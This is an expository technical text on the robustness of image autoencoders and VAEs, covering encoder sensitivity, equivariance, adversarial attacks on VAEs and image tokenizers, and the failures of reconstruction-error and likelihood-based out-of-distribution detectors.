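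Most small input changes move the code much less than the worst case. Suppose the input has n numbers, the code has k, and all k singular values of the encoder's Jacobian equal s. A random change of length ε then moves the code by about sε√(k/n), while the worst change of that length moves it by about sε. With 784 pixels and a code of ten numbers, the random change moves the code by about 0.11sε, roughly a ninth of the worst case. If the singular values differ, the gap is wider.

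Low sensitivity alone doesn't make an encoder good. An encoder that gives every image the same code has a Jacobian of zero and is useless. A good encoder responds to the differences that the decoder needs to reconstruct each image and ignores the rest.

### Why a circle does not fit on a line

The Jacobian describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, so it can fail to reflect an abrupt change slightly further away. Suppose the data are points on a circle of radius 1, and the code is the angle, from −180° to 180°. The points at 179° and −179° are 2 sin 1° ≈ 0.035 apart, but their codes differ by 358°, or 6.25 radians, so the code moves 179 times as far as the input. The Jacobian's largest singular value along the circle is still 1 at both points, because the jump lies between them.

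Neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, so their output cannot jump. Suppose an encoder returns the correct angle everywhere except in the 2° gap around 180°. Inside the gap, the code must go from 179° back through 0° to −179°, changing by about 179° for each degree of input. An input at 180° gets the code 0°, and the decoder returns the point on the opposite side of the unit circle, at a distance of 2 from the input.

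If a continuous encoder E maps the unit circle to one number, the autoencoder must reconstruct at least one point with an error of 1 or more. To see why, let −x be the point opposite x, and let g(x) = E(x) − E(−x). Moving halfway round the circle from x to −x changes g continuously from g(x) to −g(x), so g must be zero somewhere along the way. The two opposite points there have the same code, so the decoder returns the same output for both. Since the points are 2 apart, that output is at least 1 away from one of them.

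Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) show in *Autoencoding Dynamics* that if the data fill a closed surface, such as a sphere, and the code has as many numbers as the surface has dimensions, every continuous encoder and decoder will have an error of at least some fixed positive amount somewhere on the surface. If the code has fewer numbers than the surface has dimensions, large errors are unavoidable in every patch of the surface, and their minimum size depends on the patch. Continuous maps can reconstruct every point perfectly if and only if the surface fits into the code space without tearing or crossing itself. A circle fits into a plane, so a code of two numbers, such as the sine and cosine of the angle, can represent it without error.

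A low average error can hide these jumps. Kvalheim and Sontag show that when the code has as many numbers as the surface has dimensions, the average error can still be as small as we like. In the example, the mean squared error inside the gap is about 2, but the gap covers only 1/180 of the circle, so the overall error is 0.011. Halving the gap's width halves the average error and doubles the slope. Training on average error therefore favours a narrow, steep gap. Few random test points will fall in it, but a turn of 2° can move a familiar input there.

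Most image autoencoders have codes with many more dimensions than the data has factors, so they have room to avoid the problem. A disentangled model that reserves a single coordinate for rotation lacks that room. The symmetry-based models described earlier avoid the problem by representing rotation as a position on a circle.

### Rotating and resizing the code

A large movement of the code does no harm if we can predict it. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion turns a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. If we rotate the image by 90°, we might expect the grid to rotate by 90° as well. Nearly every number in it would change, but in an orderly way. This is the equivariance that the symmetry-based models aimed for. For a transformation τ, such as a rotation or a change of size, it means that

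E(τx) = τE(x)

for every image x. Kouzelis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *EQ-VAE*, tested whether Stable Diffusion's autoencoders have this property. They compared the code of the transformed image with the transformed code of the original:

equivariance error = average of ||τE(x) − E(τx)||² / ||E(τx)||²

Predicting a code of all zeros would give an error of 1. Over 50,000 ImageNet images, the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder had an error of 0.93 for rotations by multiples of 90° and 0.80 for shrinking to between a quarter and three quarters of the original size. The autoencoder in SDXL, a later version, had errors of 1.25 for rotation and 0.97 for shrinking, so its rotated code was a worse prediction of the rotated image's code than all zeros.

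These autoencoders still reconstruct rotated and shrunken photographs accurately if they encode them in the ordinary way. The quality drops only when someone transforms the code before decoding it. By the definitions in the first section, the code is right for the decoder, but the codes of an image and its rotated copy are related in a needlessly complicated way, which reconstruction error alone would not show.

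Kouzelis and colleagues give two reasons for the complication. First, convolutions are not equivariant to rotation or scaling. For example, a filter that responds to vertical edges does not respond to the same edges after a quarter turn. Second, the usual training loss has no term that encourages equivariance.

The obvious remedy, adding ||τE(x) − E(τx)||² to the loss, lowered the original autoencoder's equivariance errors to 0.32 and 0.11 but ruined its reconstructions, raising rFID from 0.90 to 118. The penalty does not prevent this because a constant code makes it zero.

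EQ-VAE instead transforms the code, decodes it and compares the result with the transformed image. The reconstruction term becomes

L_rec( τx, D(τE(x)) )

A constant code cannot make this small, because the decoder still has to draw each image. During training, τ leaves the image unchanged half the time, which preserves ordinary reconstruction. Five passes through a large photograph collection were enough to adapt existing autoencoders:

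| Autoencoder | Rotation error | Scaling error | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.15 | 25.82 → 25.95 |
| SDXL | 1.25 → 0.65 | 0.97 → 0.35 | 27.36 → 27.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.51 → 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.11 | 31.27 → 31.06 |
| VQGAN (discrete) | 1.35 → 0.64 | 1.22 → 0.55 | 19.41 → 19.61 |

The change did almost no harm to reconstruction quality and probably did not improve it. The rFID of the first autoencoder fell from 0.90 to 0.82, but five further passes with the ordinary loss instead brought it to 0.81, so the extra training explains the gain. The change did help image generators that learn from the codes. The FID of one such generator's images fell from 43.8 to 34.1.

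Errors fell much more for scaling than for rotation, and the rotation errors are still large. The tests used the same kinds of transformation as the training, so they do not show how the codes respond to a 10° rotation or a change in perspective.

### Shifts smaller than one cell of the code

Sideways shifts ought to be easier, since convolutions treat every position alike, but an encoder also shrinks the image. At a downsampling factor of 8, an eight-pixel shift should move the code by one cell. A one-pixel shift should move it by an eighth of a cell, but the code has no values between cells.

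If a network shrinks a row of alternating black and white pixels by keeping every second one, it may keep only the black pixels. When the row moves by one pixel, the network keeps only the white ones, so its output flips completely even though the pattern looks the same. This is called aliasing, where detail too fine for the coarse grid turns into a false coarse signal. A network avoids it by removing that detail before shrinking the image. The values between grid cells can then be computed from the values in the cells, so a fractional shift of the code is well defined.

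*Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) builds such an autoencoder from Stable Diffusion's. It replaces the resampling steps with exact filters, and it filters the output of each activation function, because activation functions create new fine detail. It also adds a penalty to the loss for the encoder and a matching one for the decoder. The encoder's penalty is the squared distance between the code of an image shifted by Δ pixels and the original image's code shifted by Δ/8 cells, leaving out cells that the shift pushes past the edge.

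The table shows results on ImageNet. Shift PSNR measures how closely the output for a shifted input matches the shifted output for the original input, so higher is better.

| Version | Reconstruction PSNR | rFID | Encoder shift PSNR | Decoder shift PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, retrained | 26.45 | 0.63 | 19.71 | 21.36 |
| With filters | 25.42 | 0.86 | 29.49 | 24.61 |
| With filters and penalty | 25.53 | 1.00 | 45.10 | 33.88 |
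| With penalty only | 24.59 | 4.18 | 41.46 | 30.74 |

The complete method cut the decoder's squared shift error by a factor of about 18, but squared reconstruction error rose by about 24% and rFID rose from 0.63 to 1.00. Adding the filters lowered PSNR, and adding the penalty did not lower it further. Without the filters, the penalty damaged reconstruction much more, presumably because the network could reduce it only by discarding useful detail.

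Filters alone did not make the network fully equivariant. The paper suggests that they let some fine detail through, for instance near the image border, and that training increases this leakage because the extra detail helps reconstruction. It claims that training makes both the encoder and the decoder less equivariant than they were with random weights. Its figures support this only for the decoder, whose shift PSNR fell from 29.02 to 24.61, while the encoder's hardly changed, from 29.43 to 29.49.

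This penalty acts directly on the codes, as did the one that ruined reconstruction in the rotation experiment. This one may have been safer because a convolutional network with good filters already nearly satisfies it for shifts.

### Searching for the worst change

Rotations and shifts are changes that a user might make by accident. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for the most harmful change of a limited size. In its simplest form it solves

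maximise ||E(x + δ) − E(x)||² subject to ||δ|| ≤ ε

For small ε, the quantity to maximise is approximately ||Jδ||², so the best δ points along the direction that J stretches most. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, extend this to VAEs by including the effect of δ on the encoder's standard deviations. When they moved images of digits and clothing along the resulting direction, the inputs looked unchanged but the reconstructions changed markedly.

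In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses a second image t and searches for a small δ that brings E(x + δ) close to E(t). If the attack succeeds, x + δ still looks like x, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as t.

The first results suggested that autoencoders are hard to attack. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), Tabacof, Tavares and Valle ran targeted attacks on 25 pairs of images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). Distortions of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions. Making a reconstruction resemble the target image required heavy distortion of the input, and each gain in similarity required a proportional increase in distortion. VAEs resisted the attacks slightly better than deterministic autoencoders, and models trained on MNIST resisted them much better than those trained on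 SVHN.

Part of the contrast with classifiers arises because a classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes whose scores differ by u, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Raising u from −6 to −2 lifts that probability only from 0.002 to 0.12, but an equal step from −2 to 2 lifts it to 0.88 and changes the answer. An attack on this classifier only has to move u past 0, and a reconstruction has no such threshold. Tabacof and colleagues found that the scores themselves responded to distortion about as steadily as the autoencoder's output did.

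Larger models were easier to fool. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked NVAE, a VAE with many levels of codes, using photographs of faces. They measured similarity with a version of SSIM that equals 1 for identical images. When they targeted the top two levels of the code, the altered photographs had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but their reconstructions had a similarity of only 0.25 to those of the originals and 0.65 to those of the target. The reconstructions often had the target's pose, hairstyle and smile. When the attacks included the top eight levels, the output was no longer closer to the target than to the original. The experiment used only 45 altered photographs, but it shows that many levels of codes do not by themselves protect a model.

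For a simpler VAE trained on images of clothing, Kuzina and colleagues ran the untargeted search six times per image and found that different starting points led to different perturbations. An image can therefore be vulnerable in several directions, and protecting it in one does not protect it in the others.

### Gaps in the latent space

A large change in the code does the most harm when the new code falls in a region where the decoder was not trained. Khan and Storkey attribute these regions to a conflict between the reconstruction term, which favours narrow code distributions, and the rate term, which favours distributions that together fill the prior. Narrow distributions leave gaps between them, and the loss does not determine the decoder's output in those gaps.

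Their remedy is to average two training images pixel by pixel, push the encoder to place the average between the two images' codes, and train the decoder to reproduce the average from there. They report that this made the models less sensitive, by measures based on the encoder's Jacobian, and gave better reconstructions than a higher β would. The remedy makes the decoder's output predictable in the gaps between codes, but it doesn't make that output a valid digit, because the average of a 3 and a 7 is an image of both digits superimposed.

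### Guarantees for VAEs

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure of how large an input change a VAE can tolerate. Because a VAE's code is random, even an unchanged image gives a slightly different reconstruction each time, so the measure is based on probability. A VAE is r-robust to a change δ in an input x if the reconstruction of x + δ is more likely than not to lie within a distance r of the model's usual reconstruction of x, which is the decoded mean code D(μ(x)). The margin R is the size up to which every change satisfies this condition.

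They prove that, for small changes,

R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p₀) / ||J||

where σ_min is the smallest of the encoder's standard deviations for x and p₀ is the probability that the reconstruction lies within r when x is unchanged. J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and ||J|| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is never smaller than s₁. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.84 into 1 and 0.5 into 0.

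In the worst case, a flat boundary divides the decoder's code space into a good side, where outputs stay within r, and a bad side, where they don't. A random code falls on the good side with probability p₀, so the mean code lies Φ⁻¹(p₀) standard deviations from the boundary. An input change δ moves the mean by at most about ||J||·||δ||. Once the mean reaches the boundary, half of all codes fall on the bad side and the guarantee no longer holds.

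Wider code distributions make a VAE safer only through their effect on training. If the decoder and its boundary stay fixed, widening the distribution lowers p₀ by just enough to cancel the gain the formula suggests. During training, however, a decoder that receives noisier codes must learn to give good outputs over a wider area. Camuto and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST with a constant of up to 1 added to every standard deviation, and the measured margin grew with the constant. They had also considered penalising the Jacobian directly, but this made the models worse at generating data.

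### What a higher β costs

Raising β widens the code distributions and makes the mean code less sensitive to the input. Camuto and colleagues show that the best code distribution for a given decoder is proportional to p(z)·p(x|z)^(1/β), so a large β weakens the influence of the image. In the one-number example from the section on encoder error, where the prior is standard normal and x is distributed around 2z with variance 1, the best code distribution has mean 2x/(β + 4) and variance β/(β + 4). The table applies the formula for R with the decoder fixed.

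| β | Encoder slope | Standard deviation | Guaranteed margin for r = 2 | Guaranteed margin for r = 1 | Output for x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.71 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 4.2 | none | 1.4 |

The margin nearly doubles between β = 1 and β = 10 with the looser tolerance but shrinks with the stricter one. At β = 10 the code is so noisy that more than half of all reconstructions miss the stricter tolerance without any attack. Another drawback, shown in the last column, is that the guarantee for β = 10 keeps the output near 1.4, although the input is 5. Because r-robustness compares reconstructions only with each other, a model that returned the same blurred average for every image would meet the criterion for any r.

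On MNIST, Camuto and colleagues found that a higher β gave larger margins, wider code distributions and smaller Jacobians. They too warn that too high a β destroys both the reconstructions and the robustness. Kuzina and colleagues found less benefit on images of clothing. A higher β reduced the distance that an attack moved the code, but the altered images still produced reconstructions closer to the target than to the original. This may be because, as in the one-number example, a flatter encoder brings all codes closer together, including the target's. In that example, turning the code of x = 5 into the code of x = 0 takes an input change of −5 whatever β is.

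In the same experiments, raising β worsened the average negative log-likelihood on test images, where lower is better, from 233.9 at β = 1 to 239.0 at β = 4 and 250.6 at β = 10. In the results on tetromino pieces described earlier, VAEs also usually reconstructed unfamiliar images better at a lower β, so a setting chosen to resist attacks may make a model worse on new combinations of familiar factors.

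Khan and Storkey describe a VAE that softens the trade-off by using several levels of codes and penalising statistical dependence between their coordinates. It resists attacks and still produces sharp reconstructions.

### Attacks on image tokenizers

The rounding step in a tokenizer can absorb a small change in the encoder's output or magnify it. Suppose two entries in the tokenizer's list lie at 0 and 1. If the output moves from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to 0, so the change disappears. If it moves from 0.49 to 0.51, it rounds to 1 instead of 0, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 1.

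In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked tokenizers by changing images slightly to move the encoder's unrounded outputs as far as possible from their original values. This attack needs no labels and no knowledge of how the tokens will be used. Against three image classifiers, it was nearly as effective as attacks that used the correct labels and targeted the whole classifier, except when the permitted change was very small.

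When the same attack changed each pixel by up to 4/255 or 8/255 of the brightness range, TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, while those of another tokenizer, FlexTok, still showed recognisable subjects. Yet classifiers built on the two tokenizers were about equally vulnerable. A change in the code can therefore make a classifier fail while leaving the reconstruction recognisable.

To defend a tokenizer, the researchers continued to train its encoder on attacked images, training it to match the original encoder's outputs for the clean versions. They kept the list of entries, the decoder and everything downstream fixed. One pass through ImageNet was enough. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok, averaged over three datasets, under attacks that used the labels.

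| Largest change per pixel during training | Clean images | Attack up to 2/255 | Attack up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

The first step lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points and raises it by 60 points under the weaker attack. Training against changes of 16/255 gives worse results in every column than training against 12/255. Clean accuracy falls more on harder data than the averages suggest. Training at 8/255 lowered it from 67.3% to 58.3% on ImageNet itself, which has a thousand classes, compared with 99.2% to 97.8% on an easy ten-class subset.

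The table cannot show how much of the original weakness came from rounding, because that would require an otherwise identical encoder without it.

### From attacks to ordinary changes

A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists close to x, but it is little evidence of how likely such an input is to occur. In the circle example, the steep gap was dangerous but covered only 1/180 of the inputs. Harmful inputs can be even rarer in high dimensions. For a 784-pixel image with a ten-number code, the calculation above shows that random noise moves the code only about a ninth as far as an attack of the same length, even when all the singular values are equal.

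Resistance to attacks does not easily carry over to ordinary changes, which are often much larger. An attack limited to 4/255 per pixel can move a 256 × 256 colour image a Euclidean distance of at most 7. Brightening every pixel by a tenth of the range moves it 44. A guarantee that holds only up to a distance of 7 does not cover the brighter image, even though that image may be easy to encode.

Ordinary changes, such as a turn of the camera or a shift of the object, alter the image along factors that the encoder has to track, so they may move the code much further than random noise of the same length. Whether this harms the output depends on whether the decoder can reconstruct the image from the new code. Stable Diffusion's autoencoders could still reconstruct rotated photographs, even though the codes moved in ways that were hard to predict. The only reliable way to find out how a model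 handles rotation is to test it on rotated images.

In one experiment by Camuto and colleagues, VAEs trained on MNIST with wider code distributions were better at recovering the original digit after both a worst-case attack and random pixel noise. A decoder that has learned to tolerate noisy codes would plausibly help with both. It is much less likely to help with a new factor value, which requires a different output.

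## Why reconstruction error and likelihood can miss a shift

Many systems use an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect anomalies. The operator trains the autoencoder on normal data, computes the error for each held-out normal input, and picks a threshold that, say, 95% of these errors stay below. The system then flags any later input whose error is above the threshold. With a VAE, a low likelihood or a low ELBO can replace a high error as the criterion.

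Alarms based on reconstruction error or likelihood assume that the model rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly or gives them a low likelihood. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, describes the assumption about reconstruction as widely adopted, but warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. Ordinary training does not enforce the assumption, because the loss constrains the network only at the training examples.

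An anomaly detector can miss an anomaly or flag a normal input. *What do we learn?* (2022) reports the causes of both mistakes in a test on lung disease. Some autoencoders reproduced the abnormal patterns, which left little error to detect. Others returned blurred or misaligned images, which raises the error on healthy tissue too. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) attributes missed anomalies to networks that can reproduce too many kinds of input. It also identifies the opposite failure, in which the network loses some of the directions in which normal data vary.

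### Low error far from the data

A linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs any point in its training subspace, however far it is from the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, use this to construct anomalies that have zero reconstruction error but are arbitrarily far from every training point. They start from a training point whose code lies on the outer edge of the training codes and move its projection outwards within the subspace.

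They extend the argument to networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u. Suppose the training points lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3). The encoder computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the decoder outputs (h/2, h/2), so the network reconstructs every training point exactly. The table shows how it reconstructs other points.

| Input | Code | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
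| (2, 2) | 4 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | (100, 100) | 0 |
| (−100, −100) | 0 | (0, 0) | 20,000 |

The alarm would go off for (1, 3), which is close to the training data, but not for (100, 100). It would go off for (−100, −100) only because the ReLU unit outputs zero there.

Larger ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces. Far enough out in any fixed direction, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a single linear map plus a constant. Bouman and Heskes suggest that this is why regions of low reconstruction error extend beyond the data. The error stays low only if the outermost piece also copies its input, and in their experiments the encoder and decoder did not always match there.

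Those experiments used two-dimensional datasets with 100 points per cluster, and the autoencoders compressed each point to one number. ReLU networks trained on a single Gaussian cluster reconstructed points well outside it almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the normal data occupied. When trained on two clusters, they had low error in a region between them. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, did better on the single cluster. But with two clusters, they too reconstructed a band between the clusters better than many of the normal points.

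For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on a few kinds of MNIST digit. They decoded every point of a grid in the latent space, passed the resulting images through the autoencoder and measured the error. After training on fours, fives and sevens, they found an image that resembled none of these digits but had an error of 0.014. The best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. After training on zeros and ones, a mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images. (The paper calls these mean squared errors, but with pixels between 0 and 1 a mean cannot exceed 1, so they are probably sums.)

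This search could only find images that the decoder can output, which are the ones an autoencoder is most likely to reproduce. It shows that images with no clear identity can have a very low error, but not that a camera would often produce one. Low error outside the crowded parts of the latent space can also be correct. In the model trained on zeros and ones, one such region decoded to a steeply slanted 1, which is unusual but valid.

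The failures also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some of the low-error regions vanished in one training epoch and reappeared in the next. Someone who has only normal data therefore cannot easily tell whether a particular network will miss anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalous images that the network reconstructs with low error before relying on it as a detector, using gradient descent when the code has too many dimensions to search on a grid.

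### What comes back from random pixels

In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) tested how autoencoders behave very far from their training data. They trained fully connected autoencoders on MNIST, varying only the random seed and the code length, which went up to 19 numbers. They then gave each autoencoder 70,000 images from each of ten distributions of random pixels, some mostly dark like MNIST and others mostly bright.

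With very short codes, the outputs looked like ordinary digits, but noise from a single distribution could be reconstructed as several different digits. With longer codes, each network turned the noise into nearly the same character-like shape, which was not a digit. This shape changed with the seed and the code length, so it reflects the particular network more than the input. Brightness still had some effect at longer code lengths, where the outputs fell into two visible groups depending on whether the average pixel was darker or brighter than mid-grey.

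An output that looks like a digit need not come from a code similar to a digit's. Agarwala and colleagues studied the latent loop, which decodes a code and then encodes the result. They compared its Jacobian at the codes of noise images and of digits. The eigenvalues often differed considerably on average, and the paper concluded that the codes must be far apart. This evidence is weaker than they claim, because the inequality used to reach that conclusion does not hold for all matrices. For example, changing the lower-left entry of the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) from 0 to 0.01 moves its eigenvalues from 0 to ±0.1. Measuring the distances between the codes directly would be a better test.

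Reconstruction error easily detects these images, because the autoencoder outputs a digit or a character, which is a poor copy of random pixels. Success on noise is therefore little evidence that a detector will work on inputs closer to the training data.

### Higher likelihood for foreign images

An alarm based on likelihood can also miss a shift, even though a VAE is trained to model the distribution of its data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested VAEs and two other kinds of model: PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and Glow, which transforms images invertibly and so has an exact likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, all three gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's images.

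*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) repeated the comparison. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values in an image, so lower values mean a higher likelihood.

| Training images | Test images | VAE | PixelCNN | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 2.68 | 3.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 1.51 | 2.10 |
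| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 8.89 | 7.71 | 8.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 3.57 | 4.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.39 | 2.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour images | 2.49 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 5.98 | 10.17 | 9.38 |

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the whole distribution of likelihoods shifted upwards for the dataset the model was not trained on, so a few unusual images do not explain the higher averages. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN.

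Even a perfect model can assign a higher likelihood to foreign data than to its training data. Suppose every pixel in the training data is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. For a pixel value v, its log density is −v²/2 plus a constant. The first term averages −0.5 on the training data. On a foreign dataset with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, it averages −0.125. This is 0.375 nats per pixel higher because the foreign values cluster near 0, where the density is greatest. If we swap the datasets, the log density becomes −2v² plus a constant, and the foreign data average 1.5 nats per pixel lower than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues show that for a restricted kind of Glow model, differences in mean and variance, together with the curvature of the model, can explain the result on real images.

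### Shared low-level features

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation based on VAEs with several levels of codes. The lowest level has the most numbers and represents details such as edges, while the highest has the fewest and represents more of the content. Edges look much the same in many kinds of image, so a model can describe an unfamiliar image well using details it learned in training.

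To test this, they trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, then gave both the same images. The two encoders' features were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones. The model trained on clothing reconstructed digits surprisingly well. When the researchers discarded the lower codes and let the model predict them from the higher ones, the reconstructed digits looked more like clothes. In a similar experiment on a photograph of a face, sunglasses became ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

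This would also explain the asymmetry, because the wide range of details a model learns from complex images also covers simple ones, but training on simple images does not prepare it for complex ones.

The ordinary ELBO is a poor alarm in these models because the lowest codes, with their many numbers, dominate it. Havtorn and colleagues therefore compute a second bound, L^(>k), for which the encoder supplies only the codes above level k and the model predicts the rest. Their score is the difference:

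LLR^(>k) = ELBO − L^(>k)

Both bounds equal log p(x) minus a KL divergence, so subtracting one from the other cancels log p(x) and, with it, the tendency of simple images to get a high likelihood. The difference measures how much worse the model describes an image without that image's own low-level codes. For the VAE trained on clothing, discarding the lowest level raised the number of bits per dimension needed to encode an item of clothing from 0.420 to 0.476, and a digit from 0.317 to 0.601. The digit needs fewer bits when all levels are kept, but its increase is about five times as large.

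When the model was trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested with MNIST as the foreign dataset, the score's AUROC (the detection measure introduced earlier, here from 0 to 1) was 0.964, or 0.984 with a more precise estimate of the likelihood. The ordinary ELBO reached only 0.268, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the score reached 0.891 with a ten-level model. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the value of k that worked best on each foreign dataset. In practice, nobody knows the foreign data beforehand, so the researchers suggest checking the score at every k and flagging an image if any score is unusual.

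Havtorn and colleagues warn that the score would probably fail if the shift affects low-level details rather than content. Mild blur, noise and a change of camera are shifts of this kind.

### Likelihood regret

Likelihood regret asks how much better the model could have described an input if the encoder had concentrated on it alone. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Encode the input x and estimate its log-likelihood using the encoder's code distribution.
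2. Freeze the decoder and refit the code distribution by gradient ascent on the ELBO of x. One can adjust either the encoder's weights or the mean and standard deviation directly.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the refitted distribution.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

The result approximates the amortisation gap for that input. A familiar image should gain little from refitting, because the trained encoder already maps it close to the best code.

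The table shows AUROC values that Xiao, Yan and Amit obtained with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, refitting the encoder's weights.

| Foreign images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| Single-colour images | 0.258 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.465 | 0.714 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.691 |

Likelihood regret corrects the most serious errors of plain likelihood. It scored 0.988 on digits after training on clothing, about the same as the hierarchical ratio. Changing β between 0.1 and 10 hardly affected the results. Likelihood regret was more consistent than the competing scores, each of which failed on at least one dataset. One of these, which corrects the likelihood for how well an image compresses as a PNG, scored 0.912 on SVHN but 0.032 on random noise.

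The decoder has to stay frozen while the encoder is refitted. When Xiao, Yan and Amit refitted both, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, because an unrestricted model can adapt to any single image, familiar or not. Each image took less than 0.3 seconds in their tests, but refitting would take longer in large hierarchical models. The hierarchical ratio needs no refitting and can process many images at once.

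Xiao, Yan and Amit describe their score as effective on all the tasks, but 0.691 and 0.714 are weak results. They explain that LSUN and CelebA are harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10 because their textures are similar. These two datasets are also the closest in the table to a small shift.

Regret measures encoder error, so it detects unfamiliar inputs only when the encoder makes mistakes on them. If the encoder generalises well, refitting would gain little. Training the encoder on samples from the model, as described earlier, might therefore improve its codes but make regret less effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

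### Combining several measures

If different measures fail on different inputs, a combination may catch more. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, add a classifier to an autoencoder and train all the parts together, which requires labels. For each new image they record the average distance from its code to the nearest training codes, the reconstruction error and the classifier's uncertainty. They then replace each measurement with the share of training images that have a more extreme value. The final score, SAGE, is the geometric mean of the three shares:

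SAGE = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃)^(1/3)

An image that is ordinary in two respects (shares of 0.5 and 0.4) but extreme in the third (a share of 0.02) has a score of 0.16. If any share is zero, the score is zero.

The combination helped on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Blur lowered the average reconstruction error below that of the training images, so blurred images would have seemed especially familiar if judged by error alone. However, their codes were farther from the training codes, and the classifier was less confident about them. With strong colour noise, the classifier was completely confident, but the error was high and the code was far from the training codes.

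On MNIST, the average score was 0.441 for test digits and 0.075 for transformed ones. Schreyer and colleagues also checked whether the score predicted how well a separate classifier would perform. On transformed digits, discarding images with a score below 0.05 raised that classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 0.76 to 0.90. This improvement applies only to the remaining images, and the discarded ones still have to be handled some other way.

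Mild elastic distortion of digits changed the codes only slightly, and those images had some of the highest scores among the transformed ones. CIFAR-10 photographs flipped left to right scored much like untouched ones. The score also cannot be used to detect a 5 that flipping has turned into a 2, because the result is a plausible digit. Schreyer and colleagues removed such cases from their main analysis.

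### Detecting hazards on the road

A detector can itself generalise badly. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, used simulated driving videos from the Synthia dataset and real ones from nuScenes. They wanted to detect rain, fog, darkness and dangerous movements, such as a car cutting in, without triggering the alarm when a drive from town into the countryside changed the background.

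One VAE detector takes as input the apparent motion of each part of the picture over seven consecutive frames, instead of a single colour frame, which removes most of the background detail before encoding. It uses the rate to decide when to raise an alarm. When the driving dataset changed, its average AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980, while two earlier VAE detectors that used single colour frames failed badly.

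The earlier detectors performed poorly even without a change of dataset. On simulated videos with added rain, both had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to rate rainy scenes as more familiar than dry ones. But on real videos, one of them scored 0.871, higher than the motion-based detector's 0.834. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because white rain stands out more in the real videos, which are darker.

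A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 95% of the dangerous movements in the simulated videos, only 48% of the motion-based detector's alarms were correct. Changing the latent penalty and fitting the prior to the training data raised that share to 83%.

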